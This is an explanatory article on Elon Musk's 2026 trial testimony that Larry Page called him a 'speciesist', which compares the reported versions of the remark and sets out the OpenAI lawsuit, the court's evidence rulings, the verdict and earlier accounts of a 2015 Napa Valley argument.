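# Elon Musk's Testimony About His 2015 Conversation with Larry Page

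## The two men, their companies and the lawsuit

In April 2026, Elon Musk told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exists because Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist". Musk said the insult came in a 2015 conversation in which he voiced concern that Page was not taking the dangers of artificial intelligence seriously.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, and a speciesist is someone accused of doing that. People usually make this accusation on behalf of animals, but if Musk remembers the exchange correctly, Page made it on behalf of digital minds, which are minds that run on a computer, whether or not they are conscious.

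Reporters explained the word slightly differently. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, took it to mean someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) defined it as caring more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI, and an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) defined it as putting the survival of humanity above the survival of AI. Ranking people above a machine that feels nothing is much easier to defend than ranking them above one that can suffer, and it is unclear from the one-word insult which kind of machine Page had in mind.

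Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. OpenAI's charter commits it to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and much of the quarrel among its founders was about who would control AGI if they built it.

### Page and Musk before the quarrel

Page and Sergey Brin met as graduate students at Stanford in the mid-1990s and started Google in a garage in 1998. Page became chief executive again in 2011 and held the job until October 2015, when he became head of Alphabet, Google's new parent company. In 2015 Musk was running the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

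Google was also well ahead in AI. In 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded four years earlier, and Page showed off the purchase that March in an on-stage interview with the broadcaster Charlie Rose, transcribed in TED's *Where's Google going next?* (2014). He played a clip of a DeepMind program that had taught itself a set of old video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score, and the same program learned to play all of the games at a superhuman level. Page called it "one of the most exciting things" he had seen in a long time and imagined applying that kind of intelligence to people's schedules. Neither he nor Rose brought up whether any of this might be dangerous.

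The two men were close. Musk lived in Los Angeles and often slept at Page's house when he was in Silicon Valley. Page found this funny and told Ashlee Vance, whose biography of Musk came out in 2015, that his friend was "kind of homeless." *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes the passage, in which Page describes Musk emailing to ask whether he could come over for the night. Page added that he had not yet given Musk a key.

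Musk also nearly sold Tesla to Google in 2013. Early that year, Tesla's orders were collapsing as word spread that its Model S had glitches. The company had about two weeks of cash left and had shut its factory. According to Vance's book, as CNNMoney (2015) reported, Musk thought he was about to lose Tesla, so he went to Page that March and began negotiating a sale, with a price of $6 billion among his terms. The sale never went through.

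The best-known sign of the friendship is a remark about money, which retellings have made stronger than it was. Thier writes that Page told Rose in 2014 he would rather give his money to Musk than donate it to charity. In the transcript, Rose raises the idea, saying Page "once said" he might consider giving his fortune to Musk instead of leaving it to some cause. Page answers "Yeah" and explains that Musk wants to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which is a worthy goal, and that SpaceX is a company but also philanthropic. He then complains more generally that people who work for a company to change the world never think of giving it their money too. So the contrast with charity is mostly Rose's, and Page's point was at least as much about companies as about his friend. The idea does seem to have been Page's own, though. In steve.blog's *Charlie Rose interviewing Larry Page at TED2014* (2014),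 a blogger recalled hearing Page say at a 2013 Google X event (Google X was the company's laboratory for long-shot projects) that he should leave all of his money to Musk at SpaceX.

These remarks are valuable because they are Page's own recorded words, while most of what is known about his side of the later argument comes from other people. They show warmth towards Musk and his Mars project, but they are weak evidence of what Page thought about AI. His praise for a plan to back up humanity is hard to square with accounts of that argument, because it doesn't sound like indifference to human survival. However, he was talking about rockets to a friendly interviewer, and someone can want a second planet for humans and still think digital minds would be acceptable successors to them.

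Thier notes that *Fortune* still included Musk and Page in a 2016 list of business leaders readers might not know were best friends. By Musk's account, the founding of OpenAI had already driven them apart.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its eleven founders included Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google. Musk and Altman were its co-chairs. The founders and their backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but only about $133 million had arrived by 2021, according to tax filings.

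Within two years the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to develop advanced AI, and they began discussing a for-profit arm. Musk wanted control of it, and the others refused. He left the board in 2018. The following year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

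OpenAI has had its present structure since October 2025. The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that it may weigh against shareholders' returns. After the reorganisation, the original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Later share sales have diluted both stakes, Microsoft's to about 23 percent.

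The Foundation's independence depends on who sits on its board. When the trial opened in April 2026, all but one of its directors were also directors of the company they were supposed to oversee. Musk's side can point to this overlap, while OpenAI can point to the nonprofit's legal power over the company's board.

News reports from the trial give different figures for OpenAI's value, mostly because some include new investment and others don't. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, meaning its value before the new cash went in. Roytburg's figure of roughly $730 billion matches that one. More investors joined, and the round closed in March at $852 billion with the cash included, which is the figure in Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026). Both figures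 are now out of date. By November 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about two and a half times its implied value a year earlier, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, which is also one of its largest customers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of the total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

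### What Musk claimed

Musk sued in 2024, first in a California state court and then, that August, in the federal court where the case went to trial. The defendants at trial were Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Brockman, its president; OpenAI; and Microsoft. Neither Page nor Google was a party. Musk lost in May 2026, when the jury found that he had sued too late.

Two claims survived to reach the jury, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that someone took assets given for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that someone profited unfairly at another's expense and should give up the gain. According to AI Law Wiki, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed part of the case against Microsoft in January 2026 but let a claim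 of aiding and abetting go forward.

Both claims rested on Musk's donations, which Ortutay puts at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Musk told the jury that he had contributed more than money. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone, and that OpenAI relied on this for its computing power. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity built with such help, made themselves rich through a for-profit subsidiary, and let the subsidiary take control of the charity. Musk said he lost faith gradually. He was enthusiastic at first, then began to have doubts, and by late 2022, when he questioned Altman about a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, he had come to think that his co-founders were betraying their promise.

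Musk asked the court to make the defendants "disgorge", or hand over, up to $150 billion, to unwind the for-profit company, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Shortly before the trial, he amended his demand so that any award would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, though some reports describe the $150 billion as damages, which suggests that he would have received it. The sum is nearly four thousand times what he gave, but a claim for disgorgement is based mainly on what the defendant gained, not on what the donor lost. Ortutay pointed out that a win for Musk could also have derailed OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

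Neither claim depended on what Page had said. Whether or not the jury believed Musk's story about the insult, it could have found either way on whether his donations came with binding conditions. The story gave the jury a motive for Musk's role in founding OpenAI. It presented OpenAI as a laboratory he had set up to protect humanity, which made a later turn towards profit look like a betrayal of that purpose.

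### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised the organisation would stay a nonprofit forever, and they used old emails and text messages to argue that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm when he expected to run it. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, told the jury in his opening statement that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". The defence said Musk had wanted "the keys to the kingdom" and went to court after he failed to get them (Arab News, *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*, 2026).

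Altman made the same case when he testified. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he said Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted that control to pass to his children after his death. Altman said the other founders believed that no single person should control AGI. This argument was awkward for Musk to answer, because his own story about Page depended on the danger of leaving AI in the wrong hands.

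Musk testified that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but that both would have mattered less as new shareholders came in, much as his share of Tesla had fallen to around 15 percent. OpenAI replied that he had never given any assurance that he would give up his board majority. The two sides agreed that he had asked for control but disagreed about how long it would have lasted, which would be hard to prove from any 2017 document because the arrangement never took effect.

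OpenAI also argued that Musk, who had launched a direct competitor, xAI, in 2023, was using the courts to slow down a rival that had outgrown him. Altman told the jury that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI, and accused him of poaching its staff and interfering with its business. Musk's lawyers spent much of their cross-examination of Altman on his honesty. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there were times in his life when he had not.

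Musk acknowledged on the stand that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios reported that he did not have to say much more about it because SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, a period in which securities rules restrict what a company's leaders may say. Both men had a stake in how the jury understood OpenAI's early years, because Altman was defending his job and Musk owned a competitor that stood to gain if the court broke up OpenAI.

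## What Musk told the jury about Page, and what the court did with it

Musk was the trial's first witness. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called him around noon on Tuesday, 28 April 2026, according to Courthouse News Service's *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*, and within about an hour he had told the jury about Page. OpenAI's lawyers began questioning him the next day.

Molo first asked Musk about his childhood, his companies and his views on AI. Musk said he expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he compared it to a very smart child who will one day be beyond a parent's control but can still learn to be honest and good. His story about Page tied this general worry to Google.

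### The exchange as Musk told it

Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he told Page this was insane, and Page then called him a speciesist. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes him as telling the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" He also said the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit."

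A court reporter took down the testimony, but the wording in news coverage comes from journalists' notes. The court bans recording of jury trials, and its audio stream of this trial began on 4 May, after Musk had left the stand, according to a notice on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) page. Several reporters described the exchange, including Katie Baker, who covered it from the courtroom for The Ringer (2026). *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* treated it as one of the most interesting parts of the day.

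| Report | Page's reply | Musk's reaction | Why Page called him a speciesist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" | "insane", "just crazy" | "because I care about humans more than AI" |
| The Ringer | "fine as long as AI survives" | "insane", "just crazy" | "for being pro-human" |
| *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* | "fine", so long as AI survived | "insane" | for being "pro human" |
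| Courthouse News Service | not given | "This is nuts" | for preferring humans to digital life-forms (paraphrase) |
| Roytburg | AI would bring utopia (paraphrase) | worry that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously (paraphrase) | for favouring humans over future digital life-forms (paraphrase) |

The first two versions match almost word for word. Baker also posted the phrase about being "pro-human" on social media at 12.52 that afternoon, while Musk was still testifying, so she wasn't taking it from later articles. There is little doubt about what Musk said in court, at least in outline.

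The two versions of why Page used the word differ slightly in tone, though Musk may well have said both. One is that Musk cared about humans more than AI, which is close to what speciesism means. The other is that he was "pro-human," a more flattering name for the same attitude. It makes the accusation sound absurd, because few jurors would consider being pro-human a fault.

"Speciesist" is also the only distinctive word that any of these reports attribute to Page. The rest is Musk's summary of a conversation more than ten years old. Page's position depends heavily on what he meant by "fine", which is hard to interpret second-hand. He could have been stating a considered view about AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI as the dominant form of intelligent life. Or he may have been giving an impatient answer to a friend who constantly raised the subject. Musk told the jury twice that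 his brother had banned him from talking about AI at parties.

It is less clear when and where Musk said the conversation took place. Roytburg writes that his fears crystallised during a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Her paraphrase closely resembles a 2023 New York Times account of the quarrel, both in mentioning utopia and in defining the insult. She also writes that Musk "reportedly" told the jury AI could kill everyone, which suggests that she relied partly on other people's reports. The utopia prediction may therefore have come from the Times story rather than from Musk's testimony.

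The year has better support. Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* also reports that Musk testified that Page insulted him in 2015, when Page was Google's chief executive. But that is a paraphrase too, and neither Reuters nor Courthouse News Service dates the conversation. Baker sets it at Page's home, but the setting is not in the words she quotes, and she says she recognised the story as existing lore about OpenAI. The reports also differ on whether there was one conversation or several. Musk probably did say 2015 in court, but it is unclear whether he told the jury where he and Page were.

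Musk had told the story before, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* calls this the first time he told it under oath. That may be true only of open court, since he also gave sworn evidence in a deposition in September 2025. The article notes that Page hasn't commented, and warns that everything Musk said on the stand was in service of a lawsuit. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives a witness a reason to be careful, but an oath does little to correct a memory that has become fixed over years of retelling.

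The story may not have made much impression on the jurors. Courthouse News Service found Musk monotone for most of the session and most animated when he talked about Page. Baker agreed that he was often subdued, but she thought he told this story in such a "muddled, sudden way" that she might not have followed it if she hadn't already known it.

### What the story was for

Musk dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki, leaving two claims for the jury. To prove a breach of charitable trust, his lawyers first had to establish that his money had gone to a charitable purpose.

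In his opening statement, Molo compared OpenAI to a museum with a small gift shop. The shop was meant to support the museum, he said, but it had ended up selling the Picassos, "and now they are locked where no one can see them." The Ringer reported that he then asked the jurors to write down three questions: whether OpenAI had a charitable mission to operate as a nonprofit and develop safe, open-source AI for the good of humanity; whether Altman and Brockman had violated that mission; and whether Microsoft had knowingly helped them.

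The Page story was evidence on the first question, because a donor who believes the head of Google doesn't mind human extinction has a reason to want a laboratory as unlike Google as possible. Musk told the jury that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" for AI, and that he wanted a "counterpoint" to it. He said he could have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company like his others, but "I deliberately chose this" for the public good, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

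Much of the defence evidence concerned whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations, as distinct from having reasons for making them. Brockman testified that he had never heard Musk attach a condition to any contribution. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, said in recorded testimony that he hadn't heard of any either. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no document corroborated Musk's story and that his donations had come without restrictions. KTVU's *Live updates*, a day-by-day log of the trial, records all of this, along with Musk's reply that the commitment to a nonprofit was "the whole basis" of his $38 million.

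The Page story could not close this gap, and the public record from 2015 did little to help Musk either. Reuters noted that OpenAI's founding announcement never uses the word "charity", which Musk used repeatedly in court. He also testified that he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026), so even by his own account, wanting the opposite of Google did not rule out making some money.

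Judge Gonzalez Rogers also limited how selfless Molo could make his client look. In his closing argument, Molo told the jury, "we are not asking for money." She had already forbidden him to say this because Musk was still claiming about $150 billion, even if he planned to give it to OpenAI's nonprofit. With the jury out of the room, she told Molo to retract the statement or drop the claim. Molo apologised, and she told the jurors that Musk was seeking damages.

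### Why Musk could repeat Page's words

Federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, so witnesses often may not repeat what somebody said outside court. Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true.

The second half of that definition explains how Musk could quote Page, who was not there to testify. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to know what Musk had heard because hearing it had supposedly changed what he did next, which lawyers call the effect on the listener. They did not have to prove that human extinction would be acceptable or that Musk was a speciesist, because Page's words could help explain why Musk gave money to OpenAI even if Page was wrong or joking.

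Musk testified as an ordinary witness on the separate question of whether Page said the words. He was describing something he had heard himself, and the other side could cross-examine him about it.

The rule is a greater obstacle if the story is meant to prove something about Page. Reuters summarized the testimony as Musk learning that Page lacked concern about AI safety. If Musk's lawyers had offered Page's words to prove that he did not care whether humans survived, they would have been relying on what the words revealed about Page, not only on their effect on Musk. The court might still have admitted the words, because Rule 803(3) makes an exception for people's statements about their own state of mind at the time.

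Gonzalez Rogers did not accept arguments of this kind automatically. She considered social media posts from May 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk's side said it wanted the posts only to show that he'd had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier. She excluded them because Musk had already said that he reached that conclusion, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023, so posts from 2024 could not explain what he knew then. Musk's lawyers would have had an easier argument for admitting the Page conversation, because in his telling it came before OpenAI existed and so before he had given it anything.

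None of the press accounts records an objection to the Page story. Courthouse News Service mentions a few objections by Savitt during Musk's first session, without connecting them to particular answers. A short objection could have gone unreported, and the judge had told the lawyers to keep objections to a word or so and save longer arguments for when the jury was out of the room. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives an example that would have fit here, in which one lawyer says "hearsay" and the other, if the judge asks, replies "not offered for the truth."

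### Savitt's attack on Musk's motives

When Savitt's turn came, according to Axios, he argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as anyone at OpenAI, and he did not challenge Musk's fears about it. Over hours of questions, he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. He did not argue that Page had been right.

Musk's lawyers had tried to keep xAI's business out of the trial. In Pretrial Order No. 2, Gonzalez Rogers refused, writing that Musk's involvement in xAI was "highly relevant" and that his credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue, but she would not allow a "mini-trial" about the company and the details of its articles of incorporation.

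This made Musk vulnerable, because he had told Molo that AI could end up "killing us all" unless it was kept from people seeking a profit. Near the end of the day on 29 April, Savitt asked him whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. Musk said it did, and answered "Yes" when Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk.

The answer was candid, and Musk's fears may still be sincere, since someone can think commercial AI laboratories are dangerous and still build one if he thinks others will go ahead anyway. But the answer weakened his complaint about OpenAI. If the profit motive makes every laboratory less safe, including his own, safety alone can't explain why OpenAI in particular should have stayed a nonprofit, and he has to rely on the promise he says its founders made. When asked why xAI was not a charity, he said, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial," according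 to Reuters. That is also hard to reconcile with the lesson he said he had drawn from Page.

Savitt also asked how much Musk knew about OpenAI's safety work. He brought up the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, which describes an AI model's abilities, its limitations and how its developer tested it. Musk smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" Axios pointed out that his own company publishes the same kind of document and calls it a "model card". When Savitt asked whether he had looked at OpenAI's published safety material, Musk said he didn't think it had credibility.

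Savitt challenged Musk's memory most sharply over a 2015 meeting with President Barack Obama. Musk had testified that he met Obama alone and spent an hour warning him about AI instead of asking for favours for his companies. Kastle FM reported his remark that "no one was really using" AI at the time. Savitt, who mocked the idea of Musk as "the paladin of safety and regulation", asked whether anyone but Musk had claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

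The question showed the jurors that they had only Musk's word that he had talked to Obama about AI. It did not prove that he had invented the conversation. A president's private meetings often leave little public trace, and Musk talked about AI with so many other people that he may well have raised it with Obama. The jurors had also heard only Musk's side of his private argument with Page, and he had a stake in the case.

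Yet no report mentions Savitt asking about Page. He may have seen no use in it. He had no witness to contradict Musk, and more questions would have let Musk tell the story again, perhaps more clearly. The story also suited the defence in one respect, since it was hard to reconcile with Musk's later bid for control of OpenAI.

Other witnesses spoke about Musk's attitude to safety. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk told the staff he was leaving. Achiam said Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" for fear that someone else would get it first and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam thought this was reckless and told him so in front of everyone. He testified that Musk snapped and called him a jackass, and that his colleagues later gave him a golden jackass trophy. Musk had testified that he never loses his temper. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest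 stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists that claim among his mistakes because he later raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer.

Brockman, who remembered the same 2018 meeting, said Musk told the staff that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most, and that there was no purpose in "the sheep" dictating safety if the wolves were not. Both witnesses had large financial stakes in OpenAI. Achiam put his at more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyer suggested that Brockman's could be worth over $30 billion. Still, their accounts fit the Page story quite well. If Musk believed that Google's leader was indifferent to human survival, he might well have decided that overtaking Google mattered more than caution. On this evidence, his fear could have been real and still have led him to take risks that his own researchers thought unsafe.

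Neither man is reported to have mentioned the conversation with Page. KTVU's log records no other witness discussing it either, but the log has gaps and may omit a passing mention. The coverage does not mention Page testifying.

### How far the jury could hear about extinction

Musk's lawyers also wanted an expert to tell the jury that his fears were reasonable. They chose Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions:

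- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks.
- If nobody dealt with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether. In Pretrial Order No. 2, she allowed his first three opinions. OpenAI had objected that he had no opinion on its safety practices, but she found that his evidence could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She thought the evidence would not be unfair to anyone, since Musk had also started a for-profit AI company.

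The judge excluded the fourth opinion. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those figures. She ruled that an expert may not simply pass on hearsay, and that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed anything an opinion based on those numbers could prove.

The lawyers argued about it again during the trial. "Extinction risk is a real problem," Molo told the judge. "We all could die." She replied that it was ironic that his client, "despite these risks", was creating a company in exactly the same field. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), she added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands," and told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial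 intelligence," she said, though she thought a federal court might hold one someday.

Musk kept returning to the dangers of AI. On 30 April, his last day on the stand, he said that anyone making large numbers of robots had to avoid a "Terminator situation". When Molo asked him to describe the worst case, he answered "that AI kills everyone." Before Gonzalez Rogers let him step down, she told him not to make statements like that again. SFist's *In OpenAI trial, Elon Musk really wants jury to know that AI* (2026) cites a newspaper report that she said of the jurors, "They got it. It's enough."

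By then the jury had already heard about Page, and there is no report that the judge told them to disregard it. Under her rulings, Musk could testify that he had funded OpenAI because he worried about extinction, but his lawyers could not present a case that extinction was likely. The jurors therefore heard one side of an argument about whether the end of humanity would matter. They heard no expert opinion that it might happen, and no one explained why a person might hold the view Musk attributed to Page.

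### The verdict of 18 May and the appeal

In the second week of testimony, Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe," as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. The jurors ultimately decided the case on the narrower question of whether Musk had sued in time.

The judge decided before the trial not to split it into stages, so the jurors heard the whole history of OpenAI, including the part about Page, before they considered the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. KTVU gives the deadline as two to three years, and Musk first sued in 2024. OpenAI argued that any harm he complained of happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

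Musk answered that he had been suspicious for years, but that nobody had yet done anything he could sue over. He testified that fearing somebody might steal your car is different from the theft itself. He said that neither Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 nor its $2 billion investment in 2021 had breached the trust, because investors' profits were still capped and the nonprofit was still in charge. In his view, the looting came later and was complete by 2023.

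The nine jurors began deliberating at 8.30 a.m. on Monday, 18 May, and reached a verdict within two hours. They found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to adopt its verdict, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she accepted it the same day. She dismissed Musk's claims. Microsoft also won, because she had instructed the jurors that clearing OpenAI would clear Microsoft too.

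The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). So neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether the conversation with Page happened as Musk described it. The verdict isn't evidence that the jurors disbelieved him about it, since they could have accepted his whole story and still concluded that he had known enough about OpenAI's plans to sue years earlier. The trial doesn't confirm his story either. It added only a sworn version of what he had already said, which his opponents neither challenged nor agreed to.

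Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality" and that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* also quotes his warning that the result would set a precedent for looting charities. He was right that nobody had decided the merits, but "technicality" understates the ruling. The two sides disputed when he knew enough to sue, and the jury decided that question against him after his own lawyer had questioned him about it at length.

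That makes an appeal difficult. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also said it is "very rare" to be able to appeal such a ruling, because the deadline is usually a clear rule. If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on what OpenAI's founders had promised him, and a court could settle that without deciding what Page said. Reports from May 2026 record his promise to appeal, but no ruling by the Ninth Circuit.

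## Earlier accounts of the conversation and the question of its date

The story Musk told the jury had first appeared in print nine years earlier, in a 2017 account by a guest at one of his parties. At least seven more versions were published before the trial. Nearly all the versions include the insult and Musk's alarm, but they disagree about the year, the place and what Page expected to happen to humans.

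### Vance and Tegmark

Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk came out in May 2015, two months before the most likely date of the quarrel. By Vance's account, Musk had already begun to think that Page was naive about AI. In a passage that Thier quotes, Vance wrote that Page might be working on "the end of mankind and some evil AI". Musk feared at that point what Page might build by accident, and the passage does not suggest that Page would have been content with the result.

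The first account of the argument itself comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark describes running into Page on 18 July 2015 at a party in Napa Valley hosted by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. The Tegmarks had dinner with Page and his wife, and they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page called a red herring.

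Later that night, after cocktails, Page and Musk began a debate that lasted into the early morning, as a growing group of guests listened and joined in. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and he worried that fear of AI would delay this future or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking Page to explain his reasoning, particularly why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

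Tegmark's account is the best single piece of evidence about the quarrel. He was there, gives an exact date, and published within about two years, long before Musk sued anyone over OpenAI. He was not neutral. Musk had pledged money for AI-safety research that January at a conference Tegmark's institute organised, and has since called him a friend. But Tegmark also liked Page, whom he describes as thoughtful and soft-spoken, and he presents Page's case as eloquent and deserving of a serious answer. The bigger limitation is that he condenses several hours of talk into one paragraph, mostly in his own words. "Digital utopianism" is his label for Page's view, and the insult is the only word he quotes from Page's side of the debate.

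### Musk's versions and Isaacson's

Musk told the story to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023. He said that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him late into the night about AI safety, and that when he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, Page called him a speciesist. Carlson asked whether Page had really used that term. "Yes. And there were witnesses," Musk replied, according to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'*. Futurism pointed out that he did not name them.

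The "digital god" in that headline is Musk's phrase. He said Page had seemed to want digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will," as soon as possible. Thier added a bracketed word to this quotation that made it sound as if Page hoped to become a god himself. Musk also told Carlson that Page had said publicly, over many years, that Google's whole goal was AGI. That claim is easier to check, and The Christian Post found a 2006 London speech in which Page said that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world." The speech shows an early ambition to build very capable AI, but not what Page thought should happen to people afterwards.

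A month later Musk gave a similar account to CNBC (2023). He again described long evenings at Page's house, said Page had been "quite cavalier" about the danger, and called the insult "the final straw". He also said Page had insulted him because he was for human consciousness "instead of machine consciousness", a distinction missing from the reported parts of the Carlson interview. He did not give a date or mention a party in either interview.

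Walter Isaacson's biography, published that September, instead set the quarrel at a party and specified the year. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract published in Time magazine, traces Musk's fear to 2012, when DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis warned him that machines might one day dispose of humanity. Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks later and went on to raise the danger "almost obsessively" in their late-night talks at Page's house.

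Isaacson then describes a passionate debate at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Musk argued that without safeguards, AI might replace humans, making the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since this would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and asked why machine consciousness would not be just as valuable. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," adding with an expletive that he liked humanity.

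Isaacson does not claim to have been at the party, and the passage gives no source for the exchange. Musk is the most likely source, since Isaacson spent long periods with him and Musk has the best lines. The remark about sentimental nonsense calls for particular caution because it describes what Page thought as well as what he said.

Retellings of the book introduced new errors. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* explained the insult as an accusation of favouring humans over other mammals, though the argument was about AI.

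Musk returned to the subject in November 2023. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI "was created because of discussions" he had with Page when they were friends, and he again mentioned staying at Page's house. "At one point he called me a speciesist for being pro-human," he said. This time he gave his reply as, "Well, what team are you on Larry?"

### The party according to The New York Times

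The most detailed account, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), appeared in The New York Times in December 2023. None of its reporters was at the party, but they drew on interviews with more than 80 people, including two unnamed people who had been there.

By this account, Riley gave a three-day party at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015 for Musk's 44th birthday. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page sat by a poolside fire pit and began arguing about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Page had a vocal cord ailment and spoke in a whisper, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if so, humanity was doomed. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing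 and finally called Musk a "specieist". Many guests seemed taken aback, if amused, and treated it as another esoteric Silicon Valley argument.

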